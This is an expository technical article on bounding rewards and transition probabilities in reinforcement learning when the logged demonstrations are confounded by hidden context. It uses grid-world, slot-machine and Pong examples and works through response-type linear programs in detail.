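# Partial Identification of Rewards and Transitions in Markov Decision Processes from Confounded Demonstrations

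## The demonstrator, the learner and what the data leave out

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Learning by trial and error can take many trials, which is expensive on a physical robot and may be unethical with patients, so researchers try to reuse data from another agent. Those data can mislead if the earlier agent chose its actions using information that nobody recorded. An action may then look good only because the agent saved it for favourable conditions. Statisticians call this confounding. A hidden variable influences both the action and its outcome, so the association in the records differs from the effect of the action. One response is partial identification, which replaces a single, possibly wrong estimate with the full range of values that the data and the stated assumptions allow.

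Suppose a delivery robot with a wind gauge takes a short exposed ramp when the air is still and a long sheltered path when the wind blows. After a year, the operator buys a cheaper robot without a gauge and gives it the first robot's log, which records positions, moves, next positions and rewards, but not wind. Almost every entry for the ramp is a success because the first robot used it only in still air. If the new robot assumes the ramp is equally safe in all weather, it will take the ramp even in a gale.

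Zhang and Zavlanos (2020), in *Transfer Reinforcement Learning under Unobserved Contextual Information*, study this situation in general form. The demonstrator is the agent that generated the data. The learner is the agent that receives the data and must act without the missing information, which is called the hidden context and written u. Their examples of a context include wind, lighting, and a patient's profile (age, gender, weight), which a hospital may have to keep confidential when it shares its treatment records.

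### Markov decision processes, with and without a context

The Markov decision process is the standard model of sequential choice. At time t the agent is in a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ, receives a reward rₜ and moves to a new state sₜ₊₁. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. Zhang and Zavlanos assume that the sets of states and actions are finite.

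A policy π(a | s) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare policies one needs a way to add up rewards over time, and the usual device is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its face value. The value function is the expected discounted total from a given start:

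V(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ | s₀ = s ]

Its companion Q(s, a) is the same total when the first action is a. Under the best policy the two satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over next states and r(s, a) is the expected reward. Anyone who knows the expected rewards and the transition probabilities can therefore compute the best policy without a single further trial. That is why a log of demonstrations is so tempting, and why errors in these two quantities matter so much.

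Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, extended the model to environments that vary between occasions. Their motivating case was a website whose visitors differ in age, location and device. A contextual Markov decision process is a family of ordinary ones, one per context, that share their states and actions. Zhang and Zavlanos write the transition function for context u as Pᵘ(s′ | s, a) and the reward function as Rᵘ(s, a, s′). Hallak and colleagues allowed any sequence of contexts, even an adversarial one, but Zhang and Zavlanos add a fixed distribution ρ(u) for how often each context occurs, without which the learner would have no defined average performance to aim for.

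In the main experiment of Zhang and Zavlanos, a robot moves on a five-by-five grid with walls and two goal cells. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1. Reaching the red goal gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.6 if u = 0 and 0.1 if u = 1. Reaching the green goal gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.3 if u = 0 and 0.8 if u = 1. Otherwise, reaching a goal gives −1, like any other step. The context u = 1 occurs 80% of the time. A robot that sees u should prefer red when u = 0 and green when u = 1.

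A one-step context is a hidden context that the environment draws independently at every decision. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a confounded decision process with a similar context. An episode-long context is drawn at the start of a run and stays constant until the run ends, as in the definitions of Hallak and colleagues and of Zhang and Zavlanos. The next four sections assume one-step contexts, because a persistent context leaves traces in earlier steps and raises problems of its own.

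### The transfer problem

In Zhang and Zavlanos's set-up, the environment draws a context u and a starting state at the beginning of each episode and reveals the context to the demonstrator. The demonstrator knows the best policy for every context, π(a | s, u), and follows it for T steps. It records each state, action, next state and reward, but not u. After K episodes, the learner receives the records.

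The learner then has to act in the same environment, with the same distribution of contexts, by a policy π(a | s) that cannot depend on u. Its objective is to maximise return averaged over the contexts it cannot see:

maximise over π:  E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵘ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

where the expectation covers the starting state and the context as well as the chance events along the way. Strictly speaking the learner does not need the demonstrator for this. A standard method such as Q-learning, which adjusts an estimate of Q(s, a) after every trial, would get there alone with enough trials. The transfer problem is to use the demonstrations so that the learner finds its best context-free policy with only a small number of new samples.

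Simple imitation does not solve this problem, because the demonstrator's advantage came from matching its actions to the context. The learner can reproduce only how often the demonstrator took each action in each state.

Zhang and Zavlanos require only the joint distribution of state, action, next state and reward. The records need not form trajectories, and nothing marks which of them share a context. This makes the method usable on very limited data (a demonstrator might only have answered isolated questions of the form "what would you do here?"). However, a learner with only unordered single steps cannot recover the contexts statistically as Hallak and colleagues do, because their method groups whole trajectories by their dynamics.

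Rawat distinguishes between a hidden variable as a planning problem and a hidden variable as an identification problem. Ordinary partial observability is a planning problem. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent lacks part of the state but knows how the world works, so it plans using a running belief about what it cannot see. The difficulty here is an identification problem. The model itself is in doubt because the usual estimators return wrong transition probabilities with no sign of the error.

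### Two causal graphs and the do-operator

Stating the problem exactly takes a notation that separates watching an action from performing it. The usual one is the structural causal model, which Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use as the foundation for the whole subject. Such a model consists of background variables with a probability distribution, and one equation for each remaining variable that fixes its value from its causes. For a single decision in state s, leaving out independent noise, the demonstrator's world has three equations:

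a ← f(s, u)
r ← g(s, a, u)
s′ ← h(s, a, u)

A causal graph shows these dependencies as arrows from causes to effects. With the state held fixed, the demonstrator's graph for rewards has the arrows u → a, u → r and a → r. The learner's graph has only u → r and a → r, and the whole difficulty comes from the demonstrator's extra arrow, u → a. For the learner, wind still affects what happens on the ramp, but it no longer affects who drives up it.

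The do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, expresses the passage from the first graph to the second. Writing do(a) means deleting the equation that normally sets the action, putting the constant a in its place, and leaving every other equation alone. The contexts keep their natural frequencies, so

P(r | s, do(a)) = Σᵤ P(r | s, a, u) P(u)
P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σᵤ P(s′ | s, a, u) P(u).

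The learner needs two interventional quantities for every state and action: the expected reward E[r | s, do(a)] and the transition probability P(s′ | s, do(a)). These belong in the equation for Q(s, a) above because the learner's own choice of action carries no information about u.

In the grid world, arriving at the red goal is worth 10 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 5.6 on average when u = 0, and 10 × 0.1 − 0.9 = 0.1 when u = 1. Weighting these values by 0.2 and 0.8 gives E[r | s, do(a)] = 1.2. The same calculation for the green goal gives 3.2, and both results match the true effects that Zhang and Zavlanos report. A learner that considers only the reward on arrival should go to green every time. A demonstrator robot that sees u and always picks the better goal would average 4.16 on the final step, which is more than even a perfect learner could average without seeing u.

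The log instead gives the observational distribution, which is the frequencies of states, actions, rewards and next states under the demonstrator's policy. A natural summary is the naive estimate E[r | s, a], the mean reward over the recorded cases of action a in state s. This mean weights each context u by P(u | s, a), how often it occurred when the demonstrator chose a in s, but the learner needs to weight it by its overall probability, P(u). If the demonstrator ignores u, the two weights are equal and the naive estimate is correct. Otherwise the estimate is generally wrong, and in the grid world the error is large enough to make red look like the better goal.

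### Point identification, partial identification and sharp bounds

Identification concerns whether any calculation could let the learner recover the interventional quantities from the log. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, separates this question from that of statistical error. We assume that the distribution behind the data is known exactly, as if the sample were infinite, and ask which values of the unknown quantity could have produced it. Those values form the identified set. The quantity is point-identified if the set contains one value, and partially identified if it contains several but excludes others.

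A missing-data example shows the essentials of partial identification. A machine runs 100 times and each run pays 0 or 1, but the recorder loses 20 of the payoffs. Of the 80 recorded payoffs, 48 are ones. The average payoff over all 100 runs is 0.48 if every lost run paid 0, and 0.68 if every lost run paid 1. The identified set for the average therefore runs from 0.48 to 0.68, and its width is the range of the payoff times the share missing, 1 × 0.2. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) derives the same rule for ratings on a scale from 1 to M, where the width is M − 1 times the share missing and is zero when no rating is missing.

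These bounds are sharp, meaning that no valid method could narrow them without further data or assumptions, because each end corresponds to a possible set of lost payoffs. The interval from 0.4 to 0.8 also contains the true average, but it includes averages that are inconsistent with the records. Molinari calls such a set an outer region and notes that it is often easier to compute and sometimes good enough. Even a million runs would leave the sharp interval at 0.48 to 0.68 if a fifth of the payoffs were still lost and the success rate among the rest stayed the same.

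An assumption does help. If the recorder fails at random, the lost runs resemble the others and the average is 0.6. Duarte (2026), in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, takes a position between assuming nothing and assuming this of every run, by capping the share of the population for which an assumption may fail. If up to 5 of the 100 runs may have been lost for reasons connected with their payoff, the interval is 0.57 to 0.62. Readers can then see how much of the precision comes from the records and how much from the assumption, which was the aim of the research programme that the economist Charles Manski began in 1989.

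Demonstrations have the same structure, though it is less obvious. On each visit to a state, the demonstrator took one action, so the log lacks the rewards that the other actions would have brought. These rewards are not missing at random, because the demonstrator took u into account when choosing.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any Markov decision process with unrecorded influences of this kind, another exists that has the same observed transition frequencies and mean rewards but different interventional ones. In their example, a shop manager decides each day whether to order stock, and unrecorded operating errors affect both the order and the next day's inventory. On days that begin with empty shelves, the shelves are full the next morning 10% of the time, whether or not the manager ordered. One model that fits these records gives an 82% chance of full shelves the next morning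 if an automated system is made to order nothing on such a day. A second model, in which orders have no effect, fits the same records for those days but gives 10%, and no amount of further data from the same manager can show which model is right.

### Why this is not inverse reinforcement learning

Demonstrations also leave several rewards possible in inverse reinforcement learning, but for a different reason. The data contain no rewards, so the learner infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour by looking for one that would make that behaviour optimal. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of equally plausible candidates the feasible set. This set is usually large. If a robot always walks to the green goal, a reward of 5 or 50 for reaching it would explain the behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere would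 also explain it, since every policy is then optimal.

This ambiguity remains even when no context is hidden, because an observer who sees everything the robot sees, for as long as they like, still cannot tell 5 from 50. In the transfer problem, the log includes the rewards, but the learner doesn't know what the same action would have earned in the contexts where the demonstrator avoided it. Adding a wind column to the delivery robot's log would let the learner determine the ramp's value, provided the first robot had sometimes tried the ramp in every kind of weather.

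## How hidden context biases estimated rewards and transitions

### The running example: moving up from [0,2]

In a second grid experiment, Zhang and Zavlanos let the context affect the robot's movement instead of its reward. The reward is now always 10 for reaching the red goal and 5 for reaching the green goal. On the way to red, the robot can pass through the cell [0,2], where the action "up" moves it up with probability 0.7 when u = 0 and 0.05 when u = 1. Otherwise the robot moves down. As before, u = 0 occurs 20% of the time.

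The demonstrator's best action in this cell is "up" when u = 0 and "right" when u = 1. It takes the best action with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1, so it chooses "up" with probability 0.7 when u = 0 and 0.1 when u = 1.

In an example with 1,000 visits to [0,2], 200 have u = 0. In those, the demonstrator tries "up" 140 times and succeeds 98 times. In the other 800, it tries "up" 80 times and succeeds 4 times. The log omits u, so it records only 220 attempts and 102 successes. The propensity P(a | s), the share of visits in which the demonstrator took the action, is 0.22. The joint frequency of choosing "up" and moving up is 0.102. The naive estimate of the probability that "up" succeeds is therefore 0.102 / 0.22, or about 0.46.

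A learner that cannot see u and tries "up" on all 1,000 visits would succeed 140 times when u = 0 and 40 times when u = 1, so the true value of P(s′ | s, do(a)) is 0.18.

The figure of 0.46 is a correct forecast of what happens when the demonstrator chooses "up", so the usual check, comparing the model's predictions with held-out data, would confirm it.

### The bias as a covariance

Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, trace the error to selecting records in which the agent took action a, which changes the mix of hidden contexts. In the running example, u = 0 in 20% of visits but in 64% (140 of 220) of the recorded attempts to move up.

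The size of the error follows in a few lines. Write m(u) = E[r | s, a, u] for the expected reward of action a in context u. The naive estimate is then Σᵤ m(u) P(u | s, a), and the true effect is Σᵤ m(u) P(u). With a one-step context the state carries no information about u, so Bayes' rule gives P(u | s, a) = P(a | s, u) P(u) / P(a | s). Substituting this into the first sum and subtracting the second gives

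E[r | s, a] − E[r | s, do(a)] = (1 / P(a | s)) Σᵤ P(u) m(u) [P(a | s, u) − P(a | s)].

The propensity P(a | s) is the average of P(a | s, u) over contexts, so the term in square brackets averages to zero. A sum of this form is a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high in the same contexts. The bias is therefore

E[r | s, a] − E[r | s, do(a)] = Covᵤ(E[r | s, a, u], P(a | s, u)) / P(a | s).

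For transitions, the probability of reaching s′ takes the place of the expected reward:

P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Covᵤ(P(s′ | s, a, u), P(a | s, u)) / P(a | s).

These errors sum to zero over the possible next states, because each set of probabilities sums to one. In the running example, the naive model overstates the chance of moving up by 0.28 and understates the chance of moving down by the same amount (0.54 instead of 0.82).

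With only two contexts, the covariance is the product of the two context probabilities, the difference that the context makes to the outcome, and the difference that it makes to the demonstrator's choice. For the move up from [0,2], this is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.05) × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.0624. Dividing by the propensity of 0.22 gives 0.28, which is the gap between 0.46 and 0.18.

### When the bias is positive, negative or zero

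The naive estimate is too high if the demonstrator favours an action in the contexts where that action does well. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which only the demonstrator's skill determines whether the estimate is too high or too low. A walking robot that has lost its balance must take either a small or a big step, and a hidden coin toss determines which is right. The right step gives a reward of 1 and the wrong step a reward of −1. A learner that cannot see the coin is right half the time, so either step is worth 0 on average. A competent demonstrator always matches the coin, so the logged reward is 1 for both steps, while an incompetent demonstrator always takes the wrong step, so the logged reward is −1 for both.

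These errors accumulate over a whole walk. The true optimal value from the starting position is 5.0 if the robot is unstable and 5.5 if it is stable. When Li and colleagues apply standard methods to the competent demonstrator's data, the estimate is 10 for both conditions, so balance appears to have no value. With the incompetent demonstrator's data, the estimates are −23 for the unstable robot and −42 for the stable one, so balance appears to be harmful.

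A competent demonstrator can also make an action look worse than it is, because it may choose that action mainly when all the options are bad and the alternatives are worse. Liao and colleagues mention unrecorded road and weather conditions, which can affect both a driver's decision to brake and the chance of an accident. A careful driver brakes mostly when an accident is already likely. The covariance between braking and safe outcomes is then negative, and a learner that doesn't account for the unrecorded conditions will underrate braking.

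The bias is zero if the demonstrator ignores the context or if the context does not affect the outcome. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) states the same two conditions for an omitted variable in a study of a treatment's effect. With three or more contexts, the covariance can also be zero by coincidence, for instance when a demonstrator favours an action equally in that action's best and worst contexts and the two effects cancel.

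In the first grid experiment of Zhang and Zavlanos, where the context affects the rewards, the naive estimate of the reward for entering the red goal is correct from one cell and biased from another. The robot enters the goal from [0,3] by moving up, which the demonstrator does with probability 0.7 in either context, and the naive estimate is 1.2, the true value. The robot enters from [1,4] by moving left, which the demonstrator does with probability 0.7 when u = 0 but only 0.1 when u = 1, and the naive estimate is 3.6, three times the true value. A learner that knew the reward depended only on the goal could detect the confounding from this mismatch. Without that knowledge, it could not rule out that entering from the right gives a higher reward.

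### Why a longer log does not help

The bias does not depend on the number of records, so more data reduce only the random error in the naive estimate. With 100 recorded attempts to move up from [0,2], a typical 95% confidence interval runs from 0.37 to 0.56. With 10,000 attempts, it runs from 0.45 to 0.47. Neither interval contains 0.18, and an analyst with the larger sample would rule it out more confidently.

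Survey statisticians face the same problem with large non-random samples. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) gives an identity of the same form, in which the error of the sample mean equals the covariance between inclusion and outcome, divided by the share of the population in the sample. With demonstrations, the population is all visits to a state, and the sample is the visits on which the demonstrator chose the action. The outcome is what the action would have produced on each visit, whether or not the demonstrator chose it.

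*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) shows how the statistician Xiao-Li Meng rewrote the error as a product of three factors: the correlation between inclusion and outcome, a term √((1 − f)/f) that depends on the sampled share f, and the standard deviation of the outcome. Under random sampling, the correlation shrinks towards zero as the population grows. When the demonstrator looks at the context, the correlation stays at a fixed level, about 0.39 in the running example.

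*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), which analyzes a poll for the 2024 US presidential election, derives that if the correlation and the sampled share stay fixed, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size. For the move up from [0,2], the error is about 6 standard errors after 100 attempts and 57 after 10,000. Meng called this the "Big Data Paradox" because a larger biased sample narrows the confidence interval around a wrong answer and makes its users more certain of it.

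Meng also expressed such errors as an effective sample size, the number of randomly drawn cases that would give the same mean squared error. For an unlimited log of the running example, the effective sample size is 0.18 × 0.82 / 0.284², or about 1.8. By this measure, two attempts to move up at randomly chosen times would give a better estimate of the success rate than any number of demonstrations. However, an unlimited log still confines the true value to an interval.

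### What a planner does with the biased model

On the grid, putting the observational probabilities into the recursion for Q(s, a), known as the Bellman equation, changes the choice of goal.

The way to the green goal has an unreliable cell of its own, [4,2], where "up" succeeds with probability 0.4 when u = 0 and 0.8 when u = 1. The true success rate there is 0.72. Suppose the robot stands at [0,2] or [4,2], tries "up" until it works, and then steps into the goal. After each failure it needs one extra step to climb back. If each attempt has success probability p and a fresh context, and the goal pays G, the value W of this plan satisfies

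W = −1 + 0.9pG + (1 − p)(−0.9 + 0.81W).

Solving for W gives the following values.

| Source of the probabilities | Success at [0,2] | Value of going for red | Success at [4,2] | Value of going for green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 0.18 | −0.4 | 0.72 | 2.6 |
| Naive estimates as published | 0.46 | 4.8 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| Naive estimates recalculated from the stated policy | 0.46 | 4.8 | 0.79 | 2.8 |

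The best plan is to go for green. A planner using the naive model goes for red, which has an estimated value of 4.8, and earns −0.4. This overconfidence is typical because choosing the action with the highest estimated value tends to select actions whose values are overestimated.

Zhang and Zavlanos found the same pattern when they planned over the whole grid. At the cell [2,0], the naive model predicted a return above the best return any context-free policy could achieve. The resulting policy's return in the real environment was far below that optimum. They attribute the failure to the inflated chance of moving up from [0,2].

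The last row of the table corrects an inconsistency in their paper. They report a naive estimate of 0.55 at [4,2], but their stated policy for the demonstrator favours "up" there when u = 1, which gives 0.79. They would get 0.55 if the demonstrator favoured "up" when u = 0 instead. The planner chooses red with either estimate, so the conclusion of the transition experiment still holds.

The reward experiment is less secure. The published naive estimates are 3.6 for entering red from [1,4] and 1.89 for entering green from [3,4], while the true values are 1.2 and 3.2. These estimates make red look better, but the stated policy implies an estimate of 3.70 for green, which would put green slightly ahead. Both estimates would then be too high, and a planner could choose the right goal but overestimate its reward. The planner would choose wrongly only if the biases of the competing actions differed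 by enough to reverse the actions' order.

Errors in a transition model also build up when a planner simulates many steps. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) simulates nine hours of intensive care in which a doctor knows whether a patient is at high risk but does not record it. High-risk patients receive aggressive treatment more often than others in the same recorded condition. The naive model fitted the data well one step ahead, but over several steps its predicted distribution of patients' conditions quickly moved away from the true one.

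The effect on decisions was much smaller. A policy from the corrected model earned only about 1.4% more than the naive learner's. The correction also relies on a context that persists from hour to hour, so it would not work for the one-step contexts considered here.

### A hidden opponent in Pong

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the same kind of bias in the video game Pong. Their demonstrator is a trained neural network that sees the whole screen and plays almost perfectly. The learner receives recordings of the demonstrator's games with the left side and the top of the screen masked, which hides the opponent's paddle and the score.

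The demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner and cannot reach it. Centre shots are therefore very effective in the recordings, but nothing visible explains why. In the bias formula, u is the opponent's position and a is the centre shot. The demonstrator is more likely to play the shot in positions where it is likely to score, so the covariance is positive. A learner that plays centre shots without seeing the opponent will often hit the ball where the opponent can return it.

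Pong does not fit the one-step model exactly, because Li and colleagues define their hidden variable as drawn afresh at every step, whereas a paddle's position in one frame largely determines its position in the next. But the argument about centre shots depends only on the link between the opponent's position and the demonstrator's choice.

The masked recordings were used to train two versions of the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that estimates Q(s, a) with a neural network. One had the usual design for images, and the other had a memory for earlier frames. After a million steps, their average scores were −20.8 and −20.4, compared with 20.8 for the demonstrator and −20.7 for random play. The memory could not make up for the mask because the earlier frames did not show the opponent either.

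These scores do not prove that confounding caused the failure. A third DQN, which practised in the masked game and so had unconfounded data, also scored −20.8. Li and colleagues observed that learners trained this way usually begin to improve after about three million steps, so one million may have been too few for any of the three. Their own algorithm, which allows for confounding, scored 21.0 with the same mask and number of steps, which is better evidence that the recordings contain usable information.

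## Replacing the hidden context with a finite set of response types

To find the interval that contains an action's true effect, the learner has to consider every hidden context that could have produced the log. The context could be a wind speed, a medical history or a thousand sensor readings, and the learner doesn't know which. At a single decision, though, the context matters only through the action the demonstrator takes and the outcome each available action would yield. With finitely many actions and outcomes, there are only finitely many combinations of these, so the learner can search over their unknown probabilities instead.

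### Sorting contexts into classes

For a single state s, let u stand for everything unrecorded that affects the decision or its result, including the demonstrator's random exploration and chance events in the environment. The equations a ← f(s, u) and r ← g(s, a, u) are then deterministic, so each value of u fixes both the demonstrator's action and the reward that each possible action would bring. A response type is the list of these rewards, one for each action.

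Zhang and Zavlanos list the types for three actions and two reward levels, here called low and high:

| Response type | Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 2 | Reward for action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | low | low |
| 2 | low | low | high |
| 3 | low | high | low |
| 4 | low | high | high |
| 5 | high | low | low |
| 6 | high | low | high |
| 7 | high | high | low |
| 8 | high | high | high |

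With |A| actions and |R| reward levels there are |R|^|A| types, here 2³ = 8.

A context belongs to class (i, j) if the demonstrator takes action i in that context and the context has response type j. Let q_ij be the total probability of the contexts in that class. Three actions and eight response types give 24 classes, even if u varies continuously.

This sorting loses nothing the learner could use, because two context models with the same q produce the same log frequencies and the same effects of do(a). The log frequencies follow from q because each visit in class (i, j) adds a record of action i with the reward that type j assigns to i. The effect of do(a) also follows from q, because setting the action to a yields the reward that type j assigns to a, whatever i is.

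Conversely, any non-negative numbers q_ij that sum to one describe a possible world, in which the environment draws a pair (i, j), the demonstrator takes action i, and the reward follows list j. Searching over q therefore covers every context model and adds no impossible ones, so the resulting bounds are sharp.

Because u includes luck, the search also covers models in which the demonstrator has perfect foresight. Suppose a gust determines whether a robot that tries "up" from [0,2] succeeds. In one of the models, the demonstrator tries "up" mostly when a gust is about to spoil the move. A learner who can rule out such foresight has information that the list of types does not include.

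With one-step contexts, the learner can treat each state separately. A visit involves only one state, so nothing in the log links the response types at [0,2] to those at [4,2].

### The auxiliary graph and the linear programs

Zhang and Zavlanos draw the sorted model as an auxiliary causal graph, with two hidden variables in place of u. The variable U_a is the demonstrator's choice of action, and U_f is the number of the response type:

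a = U_a
r = f(a, U_f)

The function f returns the entry for action a in the list U_f. The hidden variables U_a and U_f have joint distribution q_ij = P(U_a = i, U_f = j) and may depend on each other. This dependence is the only source of confounding. If they were independent, the demonstrator's choice would give no information about the response type, and the naive estimate would be correct.

Let S(r, a) be the set of types that give reward r for action a. With the state held fixed, the observational distribution and the effect of the action are both sums of the unknowns:

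P(r, a) = Σⱼ q_aj
P(r | do(a)) = Σᵢ Σⱼ q_ij

where j runs over S(r, a) in both lines. In the table above, types 1, 2, 5 and 6 give the low reward for action 2. The log therefore reveals the sum q₂₁ + q₂₂ + q₂₅ + q₂₆. The effect of do(a = 2) adds the same four types for visits on which the demonstrator chose action 1 or action 3, and the log says nothing about how those visits would have gone under action 2.

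The bounds on the expected reward of action a are the largest and smallest values that fit the data:

maximise or minimise over q:  Σᵣ r Σᵢ Σⱼ q_ij,  with j in S(r, a)

subject to:  Σⱼ q_a′j = P(r, a′),  with j in S(r, a′), for every reward r and every action a′

and:  q_ij ≥ 0 for all i and j.

Zhang and Zavlanos leave the last line implicit because the q_ij are probabilities, but it must be stated for a solver. Without it, negative q_ij could offset positive ones and the objective would be unbounded. The data constraints already make the q_ij sum to one.

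This is a linear program, meaning that the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns, so standard software finds the global optimum. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) calls the set of permitted q the response-function polytope. This set is convex, so a mixture of two permitted solutions is also permitted. Every value between the minimum and the maximum is therefore possible, and the identified set is an interval.

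For transitions, each response type lists the next state that every action would lead to, so there are |S′|^|A| types, where S′ is the set of possible next states. Let S(s′, a) be the set of types that lead to s′ under action a. The program is

maximise or minimise over q:  Σᵢ Σⱼ q_ij,  with j in S(s′, a)

subject to:  Σⱼ q_a′j = P(s″, a′),  with j in S(s″, a′), for every next state s″ and every action a′

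and:  q_ij ≥ 0 for all i and j.

For the move up from [0,2], Zhang and Zavlanos obtain an interval from 0.102 to 0.882, which contains the true value of 0.18.

### A case solved by hand

With two actions and two outcomes, the program is small enough to solve on paper. *Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, by Zhang and Bareinboim, gives a worked case in its appendix. A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem with a single state, like a choice between slot machines. Suppose a demonstrator plays two machines a total of 1,000 times. It chooses the left machine 300 times and wins 30, and chooses the right machine 700 times and wins 210. The naive estimates of the probability of winning are 0.1 for left and 0.3 for right.

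On any one play there are four response types: neither machine would pay, only the left would, only the right would, or both would. Combined with the demonstrator's choice, L or R, they give eight unknowns and four data constraints:

q(L, neither) + q(L, right only) = 0.27
q(L, left only) + q(L, both) = 0.03
q(R, neither) + q(R, left only) = 0.49
q(R, right only) + q(R, both) = 0.21

The left machine pays in the types "left only" and "both", whichever machine the demonstrator chose. By the second constraint, its success rate is

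0.03 + q(R, left only) + q(R, both).

The third constraint allows q(R, left only) to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.49, and the fourth allows q(R, both) to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.21. The two can vary independently, so the success rate of the left machine is between 0.03 and 0.73. In the same way, the success rate of the right machine is

0.21 + q(L, right only) + q(L, both),

which is between 0.21 and 0.51. (For the left machine, the main text of the paper prints an upper end of 0.76, which is inconsistent with the other three published ends.)

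In the model behind these numbers, the true success rates are 0.66 for left and 0.36 for right. The naive estimates rank the machines wrongly because this demonstrator sees the context and always picks the worse machine for that context. The intervals contain the true values but overlap, so we cannot tell from the log which machine is better.

The hand solution also shows that adding the known effect of another action m as a constraint need not tighten the bound for action a, contrary to what Zhang and Zavlanos suggest. Suppose the learner has tested the right machine and knows that its success rate is 0.36. This fixes q(L, right only) + q(L, both) at 0.15. But the unknowns that determine the left machine's rate, q(R, left only) and q(R, both), do not appear in that sum, so the interval for left is still 0.03 to 0.73.

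Adding more actions makes no difference. When the demonstrator took a third action, the outcomes of a and m are both unknown, and the program may pair them in any way. The grid experiment is consistent with this. Zhang and Zavlanos added the knowledge that the other actions give a reward of −1, and their interval for entering the red goal from [0,3] is 0.54 to 3.84, the same interval the program gives without that knowledge.

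### From clinical trials to demonstrations

The method comes from work on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened on a particular occasion. In *Counterfactual Probabilities*, a 1994 conference paper later put online, Balke and Pearl (2013) give the example of a party that Bob attends 90% of the time when Ann does and 10% of the time when she doesn't. Tonight neither came, and the question is whether Bob would have come if Ann had.

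The percentages do not determine this probability. If Bob never stays away out of spite, it is 8/9. If his exceptions are all fits of anger, in which he does the opposite of what Ann does, it is 1, since his absence tonight shows that he isn't angry. (The paper gives 90% for a version of the first case, but Balke and Pearl (1997), in *Probabilistic Counterfactuals*, get 8/9 in an equivalent example about a firing squad.) Balke and Pearl's remedy was to replace all unknown influences on Bob with a response-function variable, which has one value for each possible function from Ann's attendance to his.

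They then applied it to clinical trials in which patients do not always take their randomly assigned treatment. Each patient has one of four types of compliance and one of four types of response to treatment, which gives 16 combinations with unknown probabilities. The lower end of the resulting interval is the largest of eight expressions, and the upper end is the smallest of another eight.

In a hypothetical lawsuit, a company mails free samples of an antacid to a random 10% of households. Ulcers follow in 50% of the people who take it and 26% of those who don't, because people with early stomach pain take more of it and develop more ulcers. The program's bounds still prove that the drug lowers the average risk by between 15 and 23 percentage points.

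Pearl (2013) covers this approach in chapter 8 of the textbook *Causality*, first published in 2000. Later authors adapted the version in section 8.2, where Pearl calls the grouping of contexts a canonical partition.

In 2017, Zhang and Bareinboim removed the random assignment. A demonstrator's log doesn't include one, so they replaced the compliance type with the demonstrator's choice of action, which reduced the 16 unknowns to eight. They were surprised that data without random assignment could still restrict the effects at all. Zhang and Zavlanos extended the program from two actions and two rewards to any finite number of each, and added a version for transitions.

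### The size of the programs and when to solve them

The method's weakness is the number of types. Balke and Pearl give the general rule that a variable with n values has nᵐ response functions if its causes can take m joint settings. With 10 reward levels and 4 actions, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 types. Each type can occur with any of the 4 chosen actions, so the program has 40,000 unknowns. Adding a fifth action raises the number of unknowns to 500,000.

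If a robot could land on any of 25 cells, describing its transitions would require 25⁴ = 390,625 types and over 1.5 million unknowns. Listing only the cells within reach reduces both numbers. From [0,2], the robot can reach at most four cells, including its current one, which leaves 256 types and 1,024 unknowns.

The number of data constraints, |R| × |A|, grows much more slowly and is 40 in the first example. By a standard result on linear programs, some optimal solution has no more non-zero unknowns than constraints. At most 40 classes of context are therefore enough to reach each end of the interval, although the solver has to choose them from 40,000.

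The programs as stated do not need to be solved, because a simple formula gives the same answer. Solving them becomes worthwhile when the learner adds constraints that the formula cannot handle. A useful constraint limits how the outcomes of different actions can combine on the same visit.

Suppose an engineer states that the right slot machine pays whenever the left one would. This rules out the type "left only", so q(L, left only) and q(R, left only) are zero. The interval for left shrinks from 0.03–0.73 to 0.03–0.24, and the interval for right shrinks from 0.21–0.51 to 0.24–0.51. The learner would conclude that right is at least as good as left.

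In this case the engineer is wrong. The true rate for left is 0.66, and the type "left only" accounts for at least 42% of plays. The program still has a solution, so the engineer can't detect the error from the log.

If the constraint is doubtful, the learner can relax it instead of dropping it. If "left only" may account for up to 5% of plays, the upper bound for left rises from 0.24 to 0.29. *Bounding Average Treatment Effects using Linear Programming* (Lafférs, 2015) uses linear programs this way to study how parents' schooling affects their children's. Even mild departures from the usual assumptions could widen the bounds substantially.

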